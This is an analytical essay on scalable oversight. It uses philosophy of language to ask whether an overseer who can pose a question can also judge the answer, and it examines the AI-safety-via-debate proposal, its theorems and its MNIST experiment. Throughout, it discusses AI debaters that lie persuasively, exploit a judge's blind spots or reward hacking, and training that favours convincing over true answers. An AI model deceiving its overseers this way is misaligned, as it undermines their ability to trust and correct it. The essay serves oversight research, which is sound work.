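# Asking about a fact and checking the answer in proposals for overseeing AI

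## What it takes to ask about a fact and what it takes to check the answer

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems on tasks that their human supervisors cannot do themselves or easily judge. Three well-known lines of work are debate, iterated amplification and eliciting latent knowledge. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge prefers. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones and putting those to copies of a model, and researchers train the model to match the person's final answers. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows about matters that humans can't see. In each, an overseer (the person or team whose judgments train or approve the system) asks about a fact that she could not establish alone.

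Asking such a question and telling a true answer from a false one are different abilities. Philosophers of language have long disagreed about whether a person can have the first without the second.

### A coin in a sealed box

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin inside a box, seals the box and forbids anyone to open it. A judge asks, "Is it heads?" She understands the question, and it is about one fact, which side of the coin is facing up. Philosophers call this relation between words and what they are about *reference*, and it holds even though no one may open the box to check the answer.

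Now let two equally practised advocates argue before her, one for heads and one for tails. (A coin also turns up in the paper that introduced debate.) They may even know how the coin lies. That doesn't help her, because whatever the truthful advocate says ("I saw it land") the other can say in the same tone about the opposite face. Suppose she ends up accepting "heads" with probability $q$. Nothing she hears varies with the coin, so $q$ is the same whichever way it fell. Half the time the coin shows heads and she is right with probability $q$; the rest of the time it shows tails and she is right with probability $1-q$:

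$$P(\text{right}) = \tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 (1-q) = \tfrac12$$

Making her more sceptical or more trusting changes $q$ and leaves the one half where it was.

What she lacks is *verification*: a procedure she can carry out, within the time and evidence available, whose verdict depends on whether the answer is true. Opening the box would be one. Listening to the advocates isn't. A single number, her *checking power*, measures how far her verdicts follow the truth:

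$$\text{checking power} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{true}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{false})$$

For the sealed coin, both terms equal $q$, so the difference is 0. If the judge may lift the lid, the difference is 1. If the box instead has a dirty window through which she reads the coin correctly four times in five, she accepts true answers with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.2, so her checking power is 0.6. When she receives true and false answers equally often, her share of correct verdicts is one half plus half her checking power, or 0.8 here. Medical statisticians rate diagnostic tests by the same difference, which they call Youden's index.

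A measure of an overseer's checking power must assume that the answers are chosen to be accepted, which a diagnostic test usually doesn't need to assume. Suppose a judge goes by demeanour and, among ordinary witnesses, accepts 90% of true statements and 50% of false ones, because liars tend to stammer. Her checking power appears to be 0.4. But if the liars practise on her until they stop stammering, she accepts 90% of the false statements too, and her checking power falls to 0. The dirty window holds up better, at least while nobody can tamper with the glass. The figure that matters is therefore her checking power after the source of the answers has had every chance to find out what persuades her. Choosing answers to be accepted can also help her, since a truthful source can look for the clearest way to show her the truth.

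### Asking with borrowed words

The judge of the coin at least knows what each possible answer would look like if the lid came off, but people can ask many questions without knowing even that. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that he had the same concept of both (roughly, a common deciduous tree). His word "elm" still applied only to elms, so if he pointed at a tree and asked "Is that an elm?", he was asking about elms.

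*Semantic deference* is using a word to mean what better-informed speakers mean by it, without being able to identify the thing oneself. For example, some speakers can recognise elms, and everyone else uses the word "elm" to mean what those speakers mean. Putnam called this arrangement the division of linguistic labour. Similarly, anyone to whom gold matters has to learn the word "gold", but need not learn to tell gold from brass.

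Putnam attached a condition to his gold example. Buyers and sellers can do without a test of their own, he wrote, "in a society where this form of dishonesty is uncommon" and where an expert is easy to consult. The condition concerns the trade in gold and has no bearing on what the word means. In a market full of counterfeiters, a buyer who asks "Is this ring gold?" is still asking the same question about the same metal, but the answers are less reliable.

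Nor does anyone in the community have to hold the test. In Putnam's best-known thought experiment a distant planet, Twin Earth, has lakes and rain of a liquid that looks and tastes like water and has a quite different chemical make-up. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and on Putnam's estimate the scientists would have needed about fifty more years. He nonetheless held that the English word "water" already applied to H₂O alone. It applied to whatever was the same liquid as the samples people had been pointing at, and finding out whether some new liquid is the same may take any amount of research. An English speaker of 1750 could therefore ask whether a flask contained water, with a definite right answer and nobody alive who could give it reliably if the flask came from Twin Earth. (Words can also fail to pick out anything at all, which is a separate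 trouble.)

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the point from words to thoughts. A man has had arthritis for years. He believes, correctly, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles and that stiff joints are a symptom of it. He comes to fear that it has spread to his thigh, and tells his doctor. The doctor says this can't be, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, drops the belief, and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

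Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and physical history, in a community where doctors also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments. There the same words express a different belief, and nothing inside the man accounts for the difference. If Burge is right, the actual patient was thinking about arthritis all along, even though he misunderstood what it is, because his community's use of the word determined what his concern was about.

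The way the patient took the correction matters just as much here. Burge remarks that any dictionary would have supported the doctor, so the patient could have used one to catch a careless doctor's mistake. He can't use a dictionary to find out what is wrong with his thigh. He asks that question as competently as the first, but he will probably have to take the doctor's word for the answer.

### Checking, recognising and trusting

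A person who asks a question and gets the true answer may have checked it, recognised it as right once somebody explained it, or trusted whoever gave it. She holds the same true belief in all three cases, so knowing that she is right is not enough to tell how she reached it.

Checking an answer means making the verdict depend on the fact itself, as the judge does when she lifts the lid or a jeweller does when he tests the ring with acid.

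The ability to recognize a correct answer is harder to pin down. Someone with pencil and paper may search for hours without finding two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 1,022,117. If she is shown 1,009 and 1,013, she can confirm them in a minute by multiplying. Multiplying would also expose a wrong pair, however persuasively it was presented. Here the explanation gives her a way to check the answer, so the checking power is close to 1.

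People can have the feeling of recognition without any such check. Wilholt (2020), in *On Knowing What One Does Not Know*, admits to not knowing, among other things, why ice stays slippery far below its melting point, even under a person who is standing still and so makes no heat by friction. Many people would answer that the person's weight presses on the ice and melts a thin film of water. Hearers tend to find this satisfying and feel they have understood something. But the pressure under a shoe lowers the melting point of ice by only a tiny fraction of a degree, so the explanation fails in hard frost. The hearers recognised an account that sounded good, and they would have felt much the same if it had been true.

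A patient who trusts whatever his doctor tells him ends up with true beliefs because the doctor is competent and honest. He would accept a false diagnosis just as readily if it were delivered in the same manner, so he has no checking power of his own over the diagnosis. Trusting the doctor isn't foolish, since people learn most of what they know about trees, metals or joints this way. A careful patient can also ask about the doctor's training and record, or see a second doctor. But then his confidence in the diagnosis is only as good as his inference from what he learned about the doctor, and if something later gives the doctor a reason to mislead him, he won't be able to tell from the diagnosis itself.

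### The case that understanding brings checking with it

The logical positivists, who gathered around Moritz Schlick in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, held that the meaning of a sentence is the method of verifying it, so no one could understand a question about a fact without knowing how to check the answer. In *Meaning and verification* (1936), Schlick argued that explaining a word in other words only puts off the problem, so explanation has to end in ostensive definition, which is pointing at something and saying the word. If every explanation comes down to things people can be shown, then understanding a sentence means knowing what experience would bear it out. Schlick's most sweeping statement of the view was "Everything is knowable which can be expressed," which the article *Impossible Knowledge and Belief in God* quotes in order to dispute it.

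His favourite evidence came from physics. When Einstein asked what it means to call two distant events simultaneous, he answered by describing an experimental method for finding out whether they are. Einstein's opponents insisted that they already knew what the word meant without such a method. But it had no settled application to distant events until somebody supplied a test. If people can be wrong about whether they understand "at the same time", a person's sense of having asked a clear question is weak evidence that she has. So it is fair for the positivist to wonder what she is asking when no conceivable observation would count for one answer over another.

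A. J. Ayer brought the doctrine to English readers in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), but he had to loosen it. Demanding conclusive proof would rule out statements about unobservable things, statements with "most", and statements that mix "every" and "some", as a course handout from the University of Notre Dame (2011) explains. Ayer instead required that a sentence, together with other premises, yield some observation statement that those premises don't yield by themselves. This test admitted every statement. For example, "The Absolute is lazy" and "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white" together yield "This is white", an observation statement. Ayer wrote a stricter definition, but Carl Hempel objected that a sensible statement joined by "and" to a piece of nonsense would still pass. Alonzo Church then showed that, given a few logically independent observation sentences, the new definition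 admits either any given sentence or its negation. Even a repaired criterion would establish only that some observation bears on the answer, not that the asker can tell true answers from false ones.

The British philosopher Michael Dummett had a better argument, which needs no criterion of nonsense. In "What Is a Theory of Meaning? (II)" (1976), he started from the idea that people learn understanding from one another and must be able to show it. A speaker can easily show that he knows what it is for a number to be prime by running through the divisions and abiding by the result. But Dummett saw nothing a speaker could do to show that he knows what it would be for a sentence to be true in circumstances nobody could ever recognise, even if a theory of meaning implies that he knows this. His example, from the earlier essay "Truth" (1959), is the statement "Jones was brave", made about a dead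 man who never met danger. Dummett doubted that there was a fact for the speaker to have in mind if nothing Jones did or said bore on the statement. He proposed that to understand a statement is to be able to recognise whatever would establish it.

That proposal suits an overseer better than anything in Schlick or Ayer. If it is right, a person who understands a question can recognise a proper demonstration of the answer when shown one, even if she could never have produced it. For example, someone who could not find the factors of 1,022,117 can still check them by multiplying.

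### Where the case falls short

Schlick (1935), in *Unanswerable Questions*, limited his own thesis by separating questions that are unanswerable in principle, which he thought meaningless, from questions that people merely happen to be unable to answer, such as what Plato was doing at eight in the morning on his fiftieth birthday. Kügler writes in *On the Pragmatics of Unanswerable Questions* that for the second kind, people know a method of verification but cannot apply it. Someone in the room with Plato could have seen what he was doing. Ayer's example was the statement that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. In 1936 no rocket could carry an observer there, and the first photographs came only in 1959. But Ayer could say what an observer would have to see, and that was enough to make the statement meaningful.

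The question about the sealed coin is like the question about Plato's birthday. Everyone knows how to check the coin, but the rules forbid it, so the judge can't check the answer at all, even though the question is perfectly meaningful by Schlick's standard. Verificationism, even if it is true, therefore doesn't give an overseer what she needs. A claim is "verifiable in principle" if some observer, at some place and with enough time, could verify it, but an overseer has limited time, evidence and attention. The positivists understood this, and anyone who cites them to show that understanding a question equips a person to judge the answers is claiming more than they did.

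Putnam aimed his argument directly at the doctrine. He wrote that for a philosopher like Rudolf Carnap, the concept that goes with a word would ideally supply a way of recognising the things the word applies to. Putnam had the word "elm" but no way of recognising elms. A verificationist can answer that botanists have one, and Putnam would agree, since he held that the community as a whole has all the tests. But this answer concedes that an individual can ask about elms without being able to recognise them. The botanists' test helps her only if she can reach a botanist who will be honest with her. Water in 1750 is a harder case for the verificationist, who has to fall back on tests that people would come up with later.

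The philosopher of science and language Sylvain Bromberger studied what it takes to be aware of something one doesn't know. Wilholt has turned his work into five conditions: the person understands the question and has it in mind, she does not know a correct answer, the question has a correct answer, she believes that she doesn't know it, and she believes that there is something to know. None of these conditions requires a method for finding the answer or testing a candidate. Haas and Vogt make a related point in *Incomplete Ignorance*, that an inquirer needs some knowledge before she can ask, namely the tools for asking.

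Real cases of this kind are easy to find. Pebbles cover the roof of the main building of Bielefeld University, and Wilholt doesn't know how many there are and expects that nobody ever will. The method for finding out is obvious, but nobody will bother to use it. Bromberger was interested in stranger predicaments, in which a person is sure that a question has a right answer but sees a decisive objection to every answer she can think of. *The Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (1967) gives a more extreme example, in which a man asks what the meaning of life is but cannot say what kind of answer would be relevant. He then falls in love for the first time and announces that he has found the answer. The example shows that he could ask the question without knowing what he was looking for and still recognise an answer, but it doesn't show how he would have noticed a wrong one.

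People also misjudge which questions they have settled. Columbus understood the question of how far Japan lies from the Canary Islands and thought he knew roughly the answer, but the actual distance is almost five times his figure. By Wilholt's conditions, he was ignorant without being conscious of it. An overseer who wrongly believes she can judge a class of answers is in the same position. She is worse off than the coin judge, who knows that she is guessing.

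Dummett's argument is the hardest of these to answer, and philosophers have not agreed that anyone has answered it. One common reply is that people show their understanding of a sentence by how they use its parts elsewhere. The judge has called hundreds of coins that she could see. When she says "heads" about a coin in a sealed box, what she infers from it and what she would count as settling it show well enough that she is using the word in the same sense. John McDowell argued along similar lines in 1978 about statements about the past. Dummett could answer that the coin case is too easy because somebody could open the box, while his objection is to truths that no one could recognise under any conditions.

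Oversight doesn't depend on settling that dispute, because Dummett's conclusion, even if correct, would not close the gap between asking and checking. She may be able to recognise a sound demonstration, but there may not be one for the answer in question, or it may be too long to follow in the time she has. She may also accept an unsound demonstration built to look sound, which lowers her checking power. In arithmetic, she can expose a false demonstration by multiplying it out. With a diagnosis, or the slipperiness of ice, being able to recognise good evidence protects her much less against accepting bad evidence.

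### What this means for overseeing AI

Developers train AI systems partly by having people, or models standing in for them, rate the systems' answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Suppose an overseer has an afternoon to find out whether the ten thousand lines of code a system has just written contain a security flaw. She can ask the system, but she may rely on specialists for the meaning of many technical terms she uses, and the system may know more about this program than any independent expert she could consult. Training also gives the system practice at being convincing, even without any intention to deceive. It strengthens whatever earned approval in the past, and when the overseer can't tell a sound answer from a merely convincing one, both earn approval equally. As systems become more capable, she can ask them more questions whose answers she can't check.

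A proposal for overseeing such systems therefore owes its reader some reason for passing from "the overseer can ask" to "the overseer can judge the answer". That reason is its *bridging assumption*, whether the text states it or merely needs it. Four questions bring it out:

1. What fixes the subject of the overseer's question?
2. What does her verdict on the answer depend on?
3. What bridging assumption joins the two?
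4. Does the assumption still hold when the answers are optimised for acceptance?

When an overseer asks for the factors of 1,022,117, ordinary arithmetic fixes the subject, and the verdict depends on her multiplication. The bridging assumption is that the answer includes numbers she can multiply together. Optimisation does no harm here, because multiplying exposes a wrong pair however persuasive it is. In the case of the patient's thigh, medical usage and his own body fix the subject, but his verdict depends on the doctor's manner and reputation. The bridging assumption is that doctors who seem reliable are reliable. This works well in an ordinary clinic, but it would work badly if medical schools chose their graduates by how readily patients believed them.

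## How debate is meant to let a judge settle claims beyond the judge's knowledge

A patient who can't check a doctor's diagnosis can ask a second doctor, whose opinion is more useful if that doctor gains by finding a mistake in the first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on the same principle. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss. The agents learn through self-play, in which copies of one model compete repeatedly and training reinforces whatever wins. After training, the developers can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer, because the model has learned to open with answers it can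 defend.

Nobody ever tells the judge the right answer. The method depends on what the authors call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that both agents would tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone), that self-play would come close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting agents would be about as capable as ones trained with no safety measures.

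In this game, an agent refutes a lie by getting the judge to reject it. Being able to prove the lie false to a fellow expert doesn't help if the judge can't follow the proof, so the central claim is partly about the judge. The claim is false for the judge of the sealed coin, because she can't tell whether a lie or its denial is true. Within months, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for a related approach, raised the question of whether the claim holds where statements are not easy to fact-check. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides some evidence for this worry. An AI model did the judging, and convincing it of a true solution seemed considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting its blind spots.

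### A holiday and a game of Go

The first example is the question of where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, a problem the judge had forgotten. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks.

The two agents leave out nearly everything else that bears on the choice, such as the beaches, the summer temperatures in Alaska and the existence of Hawaii. A complete case would be a huge tree, with a branch for every point someone could make and every possible reply. A debate follows one path through that tree. If both agents are strong, each picks the most damaging objection, so the outcome of even a short debate is evidence about the whole tree.

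The debate is supposed to stop at a statement the judge can correctly judge. By this, Irving and colleagues mean that the other agent resigns because it doesn't believe another statement would change her mind. But that only makes her verdict stable. Suppose the judge has to decide how a coin landed, and both agents know she always chooses heads. The agent arguing for tails resigns at once, and by this criterion she has judged correctly, although she will be wrong about half the time. A stable verdict indicates the truth only if the opponent can say something that would correct her whenever she is wrong, and has nothing equally effective to say when she is right. That's a fair assumption when she is choosing a holiday, because she can look up how long a passport takes and she knows whether she likes the heat.

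The other example is Go, a board game that the program AlphaZero plays far better than any person. A novice can't tell whether a move AlphaZero recommends is good, but she can ask a second copy of the program for a counter-move, ask the first copy to answer that, and so on until the game ends and she can count the score. Irving and colleagues treat AlphaZero as a debate model in which the rules of Go replace the human judge, which gives them confidence that debate can reach superhuman performance.

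The reasoning is sound for Go. A good move is one that leads to a win, and the rules determine who has won, so the novice's final count bears directly on what she asked. But *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges that few problems are two-player zero-sum games by default. Alice and Bob's argument about passports is also a zero-sum game, but someone invented that game for the debate, and no rule guarantees that the agent who persuades the judge was right about the passport.

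### The ladder from P to PSPACE

The paper's more general reason for hope comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need. To apply its results, the authors replace the human judge with an algorithm, $H$, that reads some text and outputs one bit, true or false. $H$ must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. The agents have unlimited computing power.

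If $H$ answers questions by itself, it can solve the problems in the class P, which are those an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. This corresponds to training an AI by imitation, where people show a system how to do something they can do themselves.

The next class up, NP, contains problems for which an algorithm can check a "yes" in polynomial time once it has the right piece of evidence. As a small example, the factors of 1,022,117 are slow to find but quick to confirm. Irving and colleagues compare this to training on human ratings, which works for tasks that people can't perform but can recognise when done well. A person who couldn't program a robot to do a backflip can still tell whether it did one.

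Now let an opponent reply. Alice says $x$, Bob says $y$, and $H(q,x,y)=1$ means that the judge, having read the question $q$ and both statements, sides with Alice. With perfect play Alice wins exactly when

$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, when there is something she can say that wins for her whatever Bob replies. The simplest holiday debate has this shape: Alice wins if she can name a destination that the judge prefers to every alternative Bob might offer. A third statement adds another "there is", a fourth adds another "for every", and each addition takes the game up one level of what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Theorists believe that PSPACE is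 much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. The judge at the top of the ladder works no harder than the one at the bottom, apart from having more statements to read.

### Counting primes one half at a time

Counting prime numbers illustrates the top of the ladder. For example, there are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven. The judge lacks the patience and time to count them, so she has Alice split the range in two and give a count for each half. Bob says which count is false, Alice splits that half, and they repeat this until the range contains a single number.

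| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the halves | The half Bob calls false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 (really 2) |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 (really 1) |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 (really 0) |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the statement that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3, gets 5, and awards the debate to Bob. The judge has done four small additions and one test. Alice could have placed her extra prime somewhere else, but she couldn't have got rid of it, because if the total is wrong and the two halves add up to it, at least one half must also be wrong. If Alice had said six at the start, she could have given true counts all the way down, and her last statement would have passed the test whichever half Bob attacked.

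Doubling the range adds one round. A debate over all the numbers up to $2^{100}$, which has 31 digits, takes a hundred rounds of halving and ends in a test of a single number. The fastest direct method the authors cite would need on the order of $2^{50}$ steps, or about a thousand trillion.

The judge's checking power is 1 here, even though she never counts the primes. She tests 15 using the same definition of "prime" that determines what her question is about, which is as good a bridging assumption as one could ask for.

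The judge also leaves a great deal unchecked. She accepts Alice's claim that four primes lie between 1 and 8 only because Bob did not dispute it. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay proposing a different scoring rule, argues that the case for debate needs a judge who accepts claims about large computations until someone disproves them, and who assumes that at least one debater is honest. Her verdict therefore depends on Bob's skill as well as her own arithmetic. If he could only guess which half was false, Alice could answer truthfully once he guessed wrong, and he would catch her in one debate out of sixteen. Over a hundred halvings, he would practically never catch her. Irving and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both agents have unlimited computing power. Later researchers have described arguments in which neither debater can find the faulty step.

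### What Theorem 1 promises, and to whom

The paper's general result, Theorem 1, is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements solves the problem. The proof uses a textbook theorem that any PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of "there is" and "for every" quantifiers followed by a polynomial-time test $H$. With $H$ as the judge, optimal play gives the right answer.

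The person who sets up a debate starts with the problem and then picks a judge to suit it. In the prime debate, the judge adds up counts and tests whether a number is prime. If Alice and Bob were counting perfect squares up to 16, that judge would wrongly reject 9 because it isn't prime, so they would need a judge who tests for squares. In every case the theorem covers, the judge's test agrees with the fact because the person who set up the debate designed the test to agree.

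If the judge is a particular human, perfect play determines a definite set of answers, the ones an agent can get her to accept against the best possible opposition. The theorem doesn't establish whether those answers are true. Nobody designed her judgment to agree with the fact about, say, whether ten thousand lines of code contain a security flaw. She relies on what she knows about programming, on her habits and on whatever impresses her.

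In its discussion of human bias, "AI safety via debate" says the PSPACE argument indicates "some threshold of judge performance" beyond which debate is limited in practice only by the capacity of the models. The most favourable reading of this remark relies on the fact that one judge can serve for all of PSPACE. Every problem in the class can be translated into a single master problem about logical formulas, and a judge for that problem only has to follow simple mechanical rules without slipping, which a careful person with pencil and paper may already be able to do. But the translation has to start from an exact definition of the problem, such as a program that would solve it given enough time. "Prime" has a definition of that kind, but "secure", "fair" and "the best place for a holiday" don't, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a threshold for questions about them.

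Facts about the world raise a further difficulty. In a PSPACE problem, the text of the question determines the answer. Once somebody has written down "16", for example, the number of primes is settled. But the words "Is the coin heads?" are the same whether the coin in the box shows heads or tails, so no rule that takes only those words as its input can be right in both cases. The coin question is therefore outside the ladder altogether, rather than a very hard problem near the top, and choosing a cleverer $H$ won't help. To put it on the ladder, someone would have to include a photograph of the coin in the question and guarantee that the photograph was genuine.

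Irving and colleagues are careful to call the complexity results "analogies only", and in their conclusion they list as a shortcoming that the theory treats judges as limited but free of error. Still, the theorem is not enough to support several of the paper's hopes. In the introduction, they hypothesize that optimal play produces honest information far beyond the human judge's capabilities. They also suggest that, at least in theory, the only limits could be the models' capacity and training, not the quality of human supervision. Both hopes concern human judges, and neither is restricted to questions with exact definitions. The theorem supports the narrower but still surprising claim that, where a suitable test exists, a judge can settle an exponentially large argument by looking at one path through it.

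Irving later became more guarded about the threshold. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), he and Askell called the threshold model "only intuition" and said the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an overview from Google DeepMind, still repeats the threshold model.

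Later papers refine the mathematics. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of the transcript a judge must inspect, and for problems that debate can solve at all, the number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. It too assumes a judge suited to the problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, replace the chosen judge with an oracle that represents human judgement, a black box that returns a verdict on any short question. In their motivating example, a model drafts a contract, and a passage is correct if human judgement would find it so. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also uses the oracle. The judge's test then matches the right answer, but only because the right answer has been redefined as what human judgement would find. The theorems therefore concern what people would conclude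 if they examined everything at length, and those people could still be wrong about what a court will do with the contract.

### The limits the authors set themselves

Some questions involve more material than a person could read, such as an enormous photograph of the sky or the whole internet. For these, the paper suggests that the agents reveal small pieces of the material as they argue, but it concedes that this works only if the revealed pieces can't be lies. For example, it is impossible to debate usefully whether a coin shows heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. In the 2019 paper, Irving and Askell therefore required experiments to include some facts that the judge can look up or recognise as true once she sees them.

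A game the authors built for human players shows how one such fact can help a judge settle a larger question. Two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog, but the judge doesn't. They may tell her anything, and each may reveal one pixel, which is guaranteed to be genuine. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that, so he says the picture shows a dog lying in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals it.

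Most of the time, neither debater has to reveal a pixel. If Bob knows that Alice has misstated a pixel's colour, he can win by revealing that pixel, so he concedes the point if he doesn't. One check that neither debater can fake therefore constrains the whole conversation. The honest debater usually won in informal play, but Irving and Askell warn that this may not carry over to AI. A judge can expose a human liar by demanding a lot of detail quickly, but an AI system may have no trouble inventing it that fast.

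OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, describes the hope a little differently, as a debate that moves to simpler and simpler disputes until it reaches a claim simple enough to judge directly. But a very simple claim can still be impossible to judge directly, as "The coin shows heads" is for a judge who can't see the coin. The post concedes that people might judge badly even after the agents have narrowed the dispute as far as possible.

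For questions too hard for the debate to settle, the paper also proposes that the judge reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. For example, Alice and Bob may be debating who wins a long game, with a limit of a hundred moves, and Alice says that the game can't be decided within the limit. They then play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within a hundred moves, he has shown that she was wrong. Otherwise, she has made her case.

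With the sealed coin, an agent could make the same argument by pointing to the closed lid. In other cases, the judge may also be unable to assess the claim that the judge cannot settle the question. The authors recognize this problem. If agents pleaded ignorance too often, the developers would notice that debate had become useless. But if Alice should plead ignorance and Bob can't win by pointing that out, the developers may never find out.

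The passage closest to Putnam's elms concerns a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that a certain lemma is the first mistake, and Bob defends the lemma. They narrow the dispute to one inference: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and therefore that free functor is unique. Both agents accept the three premises, but Alice rejects the conclusion. A judge who doesn't know what a functor or an adjoint is can read this as "the A is the B of a C, there is only one C, each C has only one B, so there is only one A". The judge can then see that Alice is wrong. Alice can't switch to another step, because she began by saying where the first mistake was.

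This is a reason to think that a person can judge an answer whose words she doesn't understand. She has checked that the conclusion follows from the premises, but she has only the agents' agreement that the premises are true. She also has to assume that each word keeps one meaning throughout. In category theory, "unique" usually means unique up to isomorphism, which allows many versions that are the same for the purposes of the theory. If an agent used the word in the loose sense in one line and the strict sense in another, the inference would be invalid but would look valid to her. To catch the error, she would need the other agent to object in terms she could follow.

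Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether people are good at checking logical statements containing words they don't understand, and whether an agent could slip in a step that looks logical but isn't. Human data in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) partly answer these questions. People were highly accurate on simple inferences, even when the sentences contained nonsense words. Their accuracy was only moderate on syllogisms (arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C"), and with nonsense words they leaned slightly towards calling an argument valid. The researchers had not chosen the arguments to deceive participants, as a dishonest debater would.

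Irving was more explicit in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). His example was whether BQP, a class of problems that quantum computers can solve, contains NP. He said a person could want the question answered without knowing what those terms mean. The debaters would first explain the terms, and one who gave a false definition would lose as soon as the other pointed to Wikipedia. They would then narrow the dispute to a fact the judge could look up or work out. The judge can check what the words mean, like Burge's patient with his dictionary, but Irving recognised that she also needs a checkable fact at the end.

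Even the first stage can go wrong. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate at OpenAI about whether two other complexity classes are probably equal. The lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest expert didn't correct the misunderstanding because they hadn't noticed it.

A judge who can't understand a concept can still check that the agents followed a procedure for working with it, if one exists, as in the functor example. But people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways that nobody knows how to formalise, and the authors say that debating such questions is challenging. A sound argument may also depend on a method of reasoning that no human yet knows. A debater would then first have to convince the judge that the method is sound, which "might prove to be impossible". The authors suggest that complexity theory offers a solution for a sufficiently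 sophisticated judge under simple conditions, but they say the result may not hold when AI systems reason informally or when people can't formalise the standards by which they judge. Most of the questions an overseer would want to ask involve such reasoning or standards.

The halving method works for a simulation as well as for primes: Alice states the result after all the steps and after half of them, and Bob says which half is wrong. If each step involves chance, though, Alice can choose random outcomes that each look plausible but together produce a result that would almost never occur. The paper leaves this problem open.

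### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The paper's one formal experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each image. Irving and colleagues first trained it to identify digits from random non-black pixels, then kept it unchanged for the debates. In each debate, two agents who saw the whole image took turns revealing non-black pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one.

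The agents were search programs with full access to the judge. Before each move, they tried thousands of continuations to see what the judge would conclude. In the main version, the liar had to name its false digit at the start. It played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and was counted as the winner if any of them succeeded. In a harder version, the liar named nothing in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit.

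| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar uncommitted | Debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With six pixels and a rule holding the liar to one story, the judge sided with the truth on 88.9% of images and with the lie on the other 11.1%, so its checking power was about 0.78. That is a strong result, because the liar knew the judge perfectly and chose its pixels to deceive it. Without that rule, the figure for six pixels falls by more than fourteen points.

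Two features of the design tied the judge's verdicts to the facts. The agents could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them, and the judge had learned what digits look like from correctly labelled images before any agent tried to persuade it. The authors didn't train the judge alongside the agents because that would have assumed knowledge of the truth during the game, which debate is supposed to do without. But training the judge in advance also required labelled examples, so an overseer can't learn how to interpret the evidence this way when nobody knows the right answers.

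Most of the successful lies were that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9, which the judge was easily persuaded to believe. The paper attributes this to the rule that agents could show only non-black pixels. Without that rule, an honest agent could have ruled out an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have a white one.

### A verdict on each passage

In two places, the paper moves from what a judge can be persuaded of to what is true without explaining what connects the two when the judge is human. Elsewhere, it either gives a reason or openly states that one is missing.

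| Passage | What is supposed to tie the judge's verdict to the fact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Central claim about lying | Left to experiment in each setting | Gap admitted |
| Holiday debate, stopping rule | The opponent can no longer change her mind | Reason missing, though passport times and her own tastes can supply one |
| Go | The rules define both a good move and the winner | Reason given, for games |
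| Prime counting and Theorem 1 | Someone chooses the judge's test to fit the problem | Reason given, for exactly defined problems |
| Threshold of judge performance | An inference from Theorem 1 to human judges | Reason missing |
| The coin nobody reveals | Nothing | Gap admitted |
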